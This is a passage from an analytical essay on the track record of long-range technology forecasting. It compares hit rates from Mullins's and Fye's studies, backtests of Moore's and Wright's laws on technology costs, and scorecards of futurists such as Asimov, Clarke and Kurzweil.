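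The 37% for technology is well above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, even though the same firm applied the same rule. NASA's two documents may explain much of the difference. Of their 65 forecasts, 34 were hits. If all 65 counted as technology, 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts were hits, or 21%. The choice of documents can evidently change the hit rate as much as any factor the studies tried to measure.

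Mullins's hit rates were similar at every horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. But by the same formula, a guesser would score about 12% at ten years, 17% at 11 to 20 and 31% at 21 to 36, so the forecasters' lead over guessing shrinks from about 22 percentage points to about 5. The flat hit rates are therefore compatible with the decline Fye and colleagues found.

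Mullins also looked for a regression model that could predict the size and direction of a forecast's date error from its attributes, but found none that explained at least 80% of the variation, as required. A model could miss that threshold and still be quite useful, but the plots showed no obvious pattern either.

### Predicting whether and predicting when

Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts included the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts overall. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. A plausible explanation, given in New Space Economy, is that experts know what is feasible and what researchers are trying to build, but the date also depends on financing, procurement, regulation and supply chains.

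In the 2018 study, Mullins reports how many predicted events happened at all as well as how many happened on time, which makes a check possible. The table below leaves out the forecasts with the most extreme date errors, as Mullins's statistical tests did.

| Method | Events that happened | On time, among those that happened | Average date error | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 52 of 78 (67%) | 38 of 52 (73%) | 5.4 years | 0.6 years later than predicted |
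| Qualitative trends | 25 of 36 (69%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 7.3 years | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 63 of 107 (59%) | 41 of 63 (65%) | 5.0 years | 1.4 years earlier |
| Scenarios | 64 of 128 (50%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 6.7 years | 0.8 years earlier |
| Expert sourcing | 19 of 58 (33%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 10.1 years | 6.3 years earlier |

Quantitative trends again did well on timing, although models had a slightly smaller average error. The experts did worst at predicting both whether and when events would happen, which contradicts the idea that they are best at predicting whether. One panel from 1964 can't overturn a result from a more varied collection, but it shows that the result depends on what the experts choose to predict. Experts who predict modest advances will more often be right that they will happen, especially if the scorer waits long enough. Only about a third of the events predicted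 by Gordon and Helmer's panel had happened after more than 50 years.

The table's last column gives the signed date error, which shows whether events came sooner or later than predicted. Across all methods, early and late errors roughly balanced, as Fye and colleagues had also found. Mullins concludes that long-range forecasters are neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. But the error can be calculated only for events with a known date, and about 44% of the forecasts in the trimmed sample had no such date. Some of those events may still happen, many years late, and others never will. The RAND panel looks pessimistic because the events that did happen came six years early on average. But the researchers recorded no date for another 39 events it predicted, so the panel was too hopeful about most of the developments it forecast.

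The same problem affects much better results from TechCast, a forecasting system associated with William Halal. The National Research Council reviewed it as one of three systems that track many fields of technology and consult many experts. Each TechCast forecast gives the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. According to Kott and Perconti, Halal's annual validation studies put the average error at "+3/-1 years" for ten-year horizons. That error would be just within the 30% rule's window, so a typical TechCast forecast would count as a hit.

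That average error can't be compared directly with the 38% hit rate for the Pentagon's forecasts, because it leaves out technologies that haven't yet reached the forecast adoption level. A technology still at 5% adoption would count as a miss in a hit rate. The validation studies also apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30%, and Halal was reporting on his own system. A fixed adoption level is still useful because it makes clear that the forecast is about how widely a technology is used, not just whether it exists.

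The wording of a question can also change the date a forecaster gives. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes a 2016 survey that asked AI experts the same question in two forms, either for the chance that an event would happen by a given year or for the year by which it would have a given chance of happening. Both experts and crowd workers gave answers that implied later dates when the question fixed the year. Someone scoring the forecasts could find the same group too early or too late depending on which form the survey had used.

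### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed looked 20 to 30 years ahead and scored 76%, while Fye and colleagues found 14% for shorter horizons. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as accurate. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 predicted a guided shell for 2020, and an army fielded one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a full hit because the shell existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, the shell had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so the same forecast misses by more than seven years.

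Both verdicts are valid. The forecast would have served someone deciding in 1995 whether to fund research on guided shells well, but it would have badly misled someone scheduling the replacement of the old shells. The existence rule also suits Kott and Perconti's sources, which mostly described a war around 2020 and did not estimate a separate date for each weapon.

Researchers have scored Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* under both kinds of rule. Albright's panel accepted about 45 of the book's 100 listed innovations. Mullins's team took 32 verified forecasts from the book as a whole and counted 12 as hits, or 38%. The second rate is lower, as expected, but the gap is small and, with only 32 forecasts, could easily be chance. The samples also differ, since Mullins's includes forecasts about population and the labor force.

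The effect of the rule is clearer in three of Mullins's misses, which are 1967 forecasts about the year 2000, one on population and two on the labor force. The researchers dated the predicted events to 1965, 1968 and 1969, so each forecast counts as more than 30 years off. If "in 2000" meant "by 2000," all three would be hits and the book's score would rise to 15 of 32, or 47%, slightly above Albright's figure. That reading may be too generous, because a population that reached the predicted size in 1965 could have been far larger by 2000.

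The date rule can be just as unfair in the other direction. Albright's panel gave one of its best grades to the forecast of satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, which Japan's public broadcaster started in 1984. If a scorer dates that forecast to 2000, the window runs from about 1990 to 2010, and the forecast fails because it came true too soon. But Kahn and Wiener had predicted their innovations for "the last third of the twentieth century," and Mullins's rules use a forecaster's own range when there is one. If the scorer treats that phrase as a range, the forecast succeeds, so the same rule can give either result.

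The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 14% and 76%. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, accepted a tested prototype as proof that a technology existed, and used forecasts from different people. To separate these influences, someone would have to score one set of forecasts under both rules, keeping everything else the same.

### How much these studies can settle

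After commissioning the 2018 study, Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts. He cites vague wording, missing records, unstated confidence, the lack of a baseline, and forecasters' weak incentives to be accurate. Many of the original projects had no plan to check their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent projects ever checked theirs. The projects also rarely had several people or methods compete on the same questions.

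Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so quantitative trends may have done better than expert opinion because of the subjects people chose to study with each method. City populations change slowly and have long statistical series, while a panel forecasting intelligent machines in 1964 had no comparable data to extend. Muehlhauser also doubts how far the old exercises apply to his own organization's forecasts, which concern different questions and come from people who can draw on later research on forecasting.

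His most specific objections appear in notes that Open Philanthropy published with the article, and concern how the 2018 study turned every forecast into a claim that an event would first occur around a certain year. In 1975 NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study recorded a miss of 13 years. But the forecast seems to have been about which antennas would be in place in 1985, not when they would first appear.

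Another forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be in registered employment in 1990. It was also a miss because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the 3.6-year window, though most people would call the forecast close to the actual 1990 figure of 58.5%.

Some forecasts aren't about timing. Muehlhauser's examples include forecasts that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 and that the world's population that year would be below seven billion. Many forecasts like these received a date error of zero, which lowers the average error and makes early and late forecasts look more balanced. They also make the guessing baseline meaningless, because it assumes that the forecaster was picking a year. Mullins states that the data contained no negative forecasts (predictions that something would not happen), but the fusion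 forecast is one.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. That seems right for its ranking of methods, given his doubts about causes and the small number of documents behind each method. The overall hit rate may still be useful despite the study's flaws. The antenna and employment examples suggest that the grading was too harsh, but the study also included easy forecasts that little would change, which raise the hit rate. The net effect is unknown, but other researchers can measure it by regrading the forecasts under a better rule, because the study's spreadsheets list every forecast and the evidence used to judge it.

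A commenter on Muehlhauser's article reasonably objected to asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible in general, since the answer obviously depends on the question. A study too weak to rank methods might still show that some subjects are much harder to forecast than others. The 2018 data could show this only if the economic forecasts used the same mix of methods as the rest.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment had a better design. Each question came with a complete set of possible answers, so Tetlock knew how often a random choice would be right. The forecasters also gave probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 points on longer ones. The experts predicted about 16% of the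 variation in outcomes on the shorter questions and 13% on the longer ones. Accuracy declined only slightly, but the longer questions mostly looked only three to five years ahead and concerned matters such as elections and defense budgets, not inventions.

Waiting decades for equally careful results on technology is hardly practical. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, suggests either forecasting nearer milestones that should be correlated with the distant event or relying on people whose short-range probabilities have proved accurate. The second approach assumes that skill at short range carries over to long range. The drop from 38% to 14% in the Pentagon's database is only weak evidence against this, because the short-range and long-range forecasts there were about different things and may have come from different people.

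## Backtests of trend extrapolation

In Mullins's study, forecasts that extended measured trends had the highest hit rate, but they came from only three documents. Researchers can test a rule for extending trends far more widely by backtesting, also called hindcasting, which means applying the rule to any past data they have as if the later data were unknown, and then measuring its error. Suppose the rule is that a price will keep falling at its average rate over the previous five years. A researcher could use solar panel prices from 1985 to 1990 to calculate a price for 2000, and compare it with the real one. The researcher could then repeat the test with forecasts starting from 1991, 1992 and every later year, and for dozens of other products.

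Backtests avoid several problems with old forecasts. The extrapolation rule produces a number, so nobody has to interpret vague wording, and researchers can measure how far off each forecast was. They can also count every forecast, not just the ones people remember. But researchers know how the past turned out when they choose which rules and products to test, so a backtest isn't quite as convincing as a forecast published in advance.

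### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who once ran the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at)

Here a is the rate of decline. If a is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

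Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It relates cost to cumulative production, meaning all the units that anyone has made so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

On an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, however long the doubling takes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b, the exponent that sets this percentage, at 0.38 for solar modules (the panels without their mountings and wiring), so their cost falls by about 23% per doubling.

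The two laws have different implications for policy. If a government buys a lot of solar panels, cumulative production grows faster. Under Wright's law that makes panels cheaper sooner, provided that production causes the fall in cost, whereas under Moore's law it makes no difference. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the cause is not. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so they may cause some of the growth in production.

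### Six rules and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six rules predicted the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each.

| Rule | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
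| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" fitted each rule to all the data before a given starting year and used it to forecast every later year, then repeated this for each starting year. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair rule did worse at long ones. The Nordhaus rule fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the paper dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, because a rule with more adjustable parameters can fit chance variations in a short record that don't repeat.

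Devendra Sahal had proposed an explanation for the near tie between Moore and Wright in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, each law implies the other, and b equals the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, these rates are 0.121 and 0.318 a year, which gives a b of 0.38 and matches their direct estimate. Production grew roughly exponentially for nearly all of Nagy and colleagues' technologies, so the two laws were hard to tell apart in their data.

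Lafond and colleagues found the same near tie in a later backtest of 51 products, even though their Wright's law forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They note that a 2008 test by Alberth found Wright's law vastly better, so the tie may depend on the data and method.

Errors grew with the horizon under every rule. Nagy and colleagues put the growth at about 2.5% a year, but that figure refers to the square root of the logarithmic error, not to the cost itself. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of 2 (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about 5 (0.4 to 11 cents).

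Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

### How error grows with the horizon

Nagy and colleagues extended a line fitted through all the earlier data, which causes trouble when the latest price is far from the line. Solar prices had risen for a few years before 2009, partly because materials cost more, so their forecast begins with an abrupt drop. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

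log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is the effect of anything else that happened that year, such as a shortage or a breakthrough. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price by 20% and the drift stays the same, the expected price in every later year is 20% higher than it would have been without the shortage.

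To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and added that average once for each year ahead. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the estimated drift is never exactly right. If h is the horizon in years and K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is:

K² × (h + h²/m)

The h comes from new shocks, and the h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with the length of the forecast. With five past changes, the part in brackets is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year figure is about 32. Since these are squared errors, the extra history cuts the typical error at twenty years by a bit less than half.

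Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of prices to make as many forecasts as possible, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks seemed to carry over from one year to the next, so they added a parameter for this. The predicted errors then matched the real ones at all 20 horizons, within the margin of error. Because they chose the parameter's value to produce this match, the overall size of the errors isn't independent support for the model. The way the errors grew with the horizon is better support, because adjusting a single parameter could not have made the predictions match at every horizon.

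When Farmer and Lafond used more history, increasing m from 4 to 16, the errors fell roughly as expected if each technology had a constant underlying rate of improvement. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had long enough records to test this.

They then forecast the price of solar modules from its 2013 level of $0.82 per watt. Their data had 33 past yearly changes in the log price, with a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or about $0.30. The table applies their formula, including the parameter for shocks that carry over, to these rounded figures.

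| Year | Central forecast (2013 dollars per watt) | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The top of the band for 2023 is about 17 times its bottom. The band includes the 2013 price, so the method could not rule out a decade with no progress.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for 2023 of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. That is well inside the forecast's band and about a quarter below its central value. One success with such a wide band is weak evidence for the method, but the central forecast would still have been more useful than assuming that the 2013 price would hold, which would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.5.

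A price forecast also implies a date for reaching a given price, and the same price error shifts that date more when prices fall slowly. At solar's rate of decline, a price that is twice the forecast is about seven years behind schedule. For computer memory, which had a drift of −0.45, it is only a year and a half behind. By a rough calculation from Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year forecast of when solar modules reach a certain price would be right to within three years, the window under the 30% rule, only about a third of the time, compared with about half the time for memory. A method with well-understood errors can therefore still miss most of its dates.

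Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks. By the same formula, the ten-year band for the price of memory extends a factor of about 36 either way, compared with about 4 for solar modules. But memory got cheaper so quickly that the chance that its price would not fall over ten years was about 1%, compared with about 8% for solar. This fits Albright's explanation for the success of computing forecasts. Forecasters could be nearly certain that computers would become much cheaper without knowing by how much.

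### Experts and models on energy costs

Trend rules have also done well against experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies whose future costs experts had earlier forecast as ranges. They made their own forecasts from the data available at various past dates, using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets with the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did.

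The experts tended to give narrower ranges than the models, at least in forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues also compared, and a narrower range is less likely to contain the actual cost. But width can't be the whole explanation, because the models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports this result.

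Both experts and models were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same policies helped several technologies at once. The forecasts also looked ten years ahead at most. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, and experts are often the only source for a technology too new to have data.

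Baumgärtner and Farmer report that large models of the economy, energy and climate used to overestimate the future costs of renewable energy substantially, while simple trend forecasts did quite well. They compared their own forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models, and about 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs than their central forecast. Most of the difference disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs, so some bad forecasts may come from old data rather than a bad theory of progress.

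### Trends that bend or jump

A trend in a total can hide different trends in its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind and solar power into components, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. Solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm both fell by about 12% a year. Wind turbines fell by 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecast based only on the total cost would miss.

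Moore's and Wright's laws will give different forecasts for solar costs once production growth slows. Growth has to slow because, at their current rates, wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Moore's law puts the cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law, with slower production growth, puts it at $12 to $15. The backtests include too few cases of slowing production growth to help much in choosing between these figures.

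Sometimes the rate of progress changes. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) forecasts that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming the mass launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. It uses 2010 because the cost trend seems to have steepened around then. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the trend in AI capability may have become nearly twice as steep in April 2024. After such a break, the advice to use as much history as possible no longer clearly holds, because the full record averages in the old rate. But using only the years since the break leaves forecasters with little data.

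The best available performance may improve less smoothly than average cost. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records for electronic components. They looked for years in which the performance of the leading products rose by more than about 26%. In 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of these bursts lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over three years came in the first year, but this figure is partly a product of the method, which only counted periods that began with a large gain.

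They then tried to forecast further advances in 204 capabilities. Forecasts that also used the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers were no better than those based only on the leading products' history. A long-run trend may therefore give someone planning a product around a component a reasonable idea of the component's performance in ten years, but not of the year when the next big improvement will arrive.

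### Technologies without a record

Backtests can include only technologies that left data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes any product that failed within ten years. Lafond and colleagues' data came mostly from published studies of falling costs, and they warn of a "strong sample bias." The technologies are also concentrated in a few industries. Of the 53 that Farmer and Lafond tested, 39 were chemicals, plastics or metals, and the data for many of these came from a single book published in 1972.

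Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Experts had for decades underestimated its costs by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond chose the 13 using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Dropping them may not have made the errors look much smaller, since a random walk can also describe a price with no trend. But without them, the tests provide little evidence about how often a promising technology fails to get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of the remaining 53 at random, but that can't show how including the 13 would have changed the results.

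These tests are not very independent of one another either. Farmer co-wrote the 2013, 2015 and 2017 backtests, and all three draw mainly on the same database.

Within these limits, the results support giving a range for the future cost of a technology with a long record, or for its performance when that can be expressed as a cost, such as the price of a transistor or of sequencing a genome. They are much less helpful for a new technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that equally defensible versions of Wright's law gave very different forecasts for electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, even with the same assumed rate of learning. The forecasts depended on choices such as whether experience with one design also makes other designs cheaper.

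When a technology has a short cost record, forecasters can use learning rates from similar technologies. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much it must be customized for each site, then applied the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is promising, but all three technologies had succeeded well enough to have a cost history.

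Even this method needs a design for experts to rate, and Kahn and Wiener had none for human hibernation. A backtest of solar panels or memory chips therefore has little bearing on predictions of that kind. The backtests also measured only costs, not what people did with the products, so they can't support the much broader predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil has drawn from exponential curves. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules, for example, would have been the same whether households put the panels on their roofs or power companies put them in fields.

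## Scorecards of well-known futurists

Ray Kurzweil judged that 86% of the predictions for 2009 in one of his books had come true or nearly so. One group of volunteers who graded predictions from that book put the figure at 42%, and another put it at 30%. The programmer Dan Luu, using a list that also covered later years, put it at 7%. Scorers of individual futurists often disagree this widely. A popular book can mix capability, timeline, structural and effect predictions in one paragraph, and its author seldom explains how to measure them, so scorers have to supply many of the criteria themselves.

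### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The fullest of these scorecards, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), covers the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Arb, the research group that Karnofsky hired, gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It searched the files for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds it found. A prediction earned 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their criticism.

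Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores therefore measure how well the writers predicted what would happen much more than when it would happen.

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky counts only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and he excludes ambiguous ones from the hit rate. The table gives his figures, except for the third column, which is his totals minus his technology results. "Difficult" predictions are those Arb rated in the top two levels of its five-level difficulty scale.

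| Writer | All predictions | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

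Karnofsky considers Asimov impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein bad. In his 1964 predictions for 2014, Asimov was right that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly float a foot or two above the surface. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein contradicted himself, predicting that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would conquer the cold along with cancer and tooth decay.

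Arb put 69 of the 458 predictions in the middle category, for ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu objects to leaving near misses out of the hit rate because they are still misses. If all 69 count as misses, the overall hit rate falls from 44% to 37%. Asimov's technology score falls further, from 73% to 48%, because 8 of his 23 technology predictions were in that category. His lead over Clarke, who gets 43% by the same rule, shrinks to five percentage points.

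The difficulty grades are also less informative than they look. Harder predictions should fail more often, and Heinlein's did, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest. This may be luck, since the numbers are small. Graders may also have found unusually detailed predictions more impressive once the details had turned out to be right.

### Technology and what people do with it

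Arb sorted the predictions into three classes: what a technology could do, how technology would interact with the economy, and how it would interact with culture. This comes close to comparing capability predictions with effect predictions. Karnofsky's tables combine the last two classes, which together had a hit rate of 35%, compared with 51% for technology alone. All three writers did better on technology.

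Luck would produce a gap this large about one time in 500 if the predictions were independent, but they aren't, since each writer returned to the same few themes. Clarke also made 71% of the scored predictions, and luck would produce a gap as large as his, 51% against 40%, about one time in 13. The overall gap remains, at 42% against 31%, if ambiguous cases and near misses count as misses.

Part of the gap probably arises because it is easier for a technology to exist than to be adopted, and most claims about the economy depend on adoption. Arb's classes also don't match the four kinds of claim exactly. A prediction about who would own or run a technology is structural, but Arb would presumably class it as economic, along with predictions about jobs and wealth.

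Whether a prediction is about a capability or its use can depend on how it is read. In 1964 Clarke predicted that, perhaps within 50 years, satellites would let a person conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb scored this as right. Karnofsky assumes Clarke meant that people could make business calls from Bali, not that they would lose no productivity by working there. On that reading the prediction is about a capability and is true, but the broader reading makes it a prediction about effects, which would be much harder to defend.

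### Luu's low scores and his explanation for them

To avoid picking the sample himself, Luu started in 2022 from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had written mostly about the far future, and others, such as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, had made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. He gave percentage scores to three of the futurists. For comparison, he added people whose forecasts he remembered as good, including Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google.

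| Forecaster | What Luu scored | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | No count given | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | A 2004 blog post, mostly about the next 5 to 10 years | 4.5 of 9 | 50% |

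Luu graded predictions as written. Every part of a prediction had to be true, and he skipped anything the author said only "may" happen. But he gave credit for a correct prediction even when the author's reasons were wrong. Dixon, for example, rightly expected home workers to back up their data online, but he thought they would have to because a hard disk held a thousand times as much as a floppy disk. Zip drives and tape had already solved that problem, and people moved to online backup because it was more convenient.

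Kaku's 3% appears to be half a point out of about 17 predictions, since Luu says it would be 6% if the one prediction he gave half credit had received full credit. Luu also merged a whole group of predictions that assumed microprocessors as cheap as scrap paper into a single miss. About 17 cases are too few to show that Kaku was a worse forecaster than Dixon.

Luu mainly faults these futurists for applying one or two big ideas to every subject, whether or not they understood it. Kaku expected fiber optics to survive but microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, because he thought of only fiber optics as a quantum technology. Several futurists took Moore's law to mean that everything good about computers would double every 18 months. Luu recalls that by the late 1990s undergraduate courses were teaching why computer performance would soon grow more slowly. A reasonable forecast in 2000 about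 the computers of 2022 would have covered a range of outcomes and given a lot of weight to a slowdown.

This criticism is consistent with the backtests, in which simple extrapolation did well without any knowledge of how the products worked. Those rules used the average rate of past change, while the futurists Luu criticizes often used a faster one. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with growth tending to slow. Extending the measured trend would have given a much more accurate forecast. Kurzweil later postponed his prediction, and in 2016 he expected people to be gaining a year of life every year by 2029.

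Dixon's extrapolation about phone lines failed in another way. He was roughly right about how far the price of a line would fall, but he concluded from this that by 2005 most households in wealthy countries would have several phone numbers, and that most executives would have far more lines at home than they had at work when he made the prediction. He believed this even though he also expected, correctly, that mobile phones would take over most uses of the landline.

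Dixon also thought that calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop tracking them individually. But logging a call costs almost nothing, and Luu's phone bill still lists his calls even though he doesn't pay for each one. Dixon was right about the price but wrong about how households and phone companies would respond to it.

Luu contrasts these authors with people who knew their field in detail, such as Yegge and the Microsoft executives whose internal memos he admires. His evidence for this second group is much weaker because he chose them from memory, which he admits introduces "quite a few potential biases", since people remember forecasters who turned out to be right. He doubts that Yegge was just lucky, because Yegge kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him. This helps a little, but Luu also judged the later predictions himself.

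Yegge's predictions were for the near future and mostly described moderate changes, which could account for his score even if he knew no more than the futurists. Luu replies that the futurists did badly on the near future too. In 1998, for example, Dixon predicted that a scanner in the rubbish bin would be ordering people's food by 2000 and that voice recognition would have replaced push-button phone menus by 2002. This answers the objection about time horizons, but Dixon's short-range predictions were still bold, so the moderation of Yegge's predictions could still explain his score.

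Yegge's result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. He gets 4.5 out of 9 when his predictions are judged as written, but Luu would give him between 7 and 8 for being right about the direction of events. Yegge thought readers discussing Luu's review had been too generous to him.

The economist Bryan Caplan's record shows how much modest claims can raise a hit rate. By his own report, he has won all 23 of his public bets. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes that Caplan was sometimes lucky, as when he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and won by a month. Luu thinks such bets are useful for testing wild claims, but points out that this method can't reveal a big change until it is already very likely.

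### Five scores for Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book he wrote in the 1990s. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up his 86% accuracy figure.

Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 172 statements about 2009 from the same book and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). The volunteers used a five-point scale: "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" and "false". Armstrong wrote that he recruited on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each working through the statements in a different random order. A separate group graded the statements through Youtopia, a site where volunteers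 earned points for their work.

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong prepared 105 statements from the book's predictions and again asked for volunteers to grade them. Thirty-four people sent back grades in 2020.

| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | Correct or essentially correct | 86% |
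| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | True as written | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all the grades they gave, so statements have more weight if more people graded them. In 2013, averaging across the nine assessors instead made very little difference to the figures.

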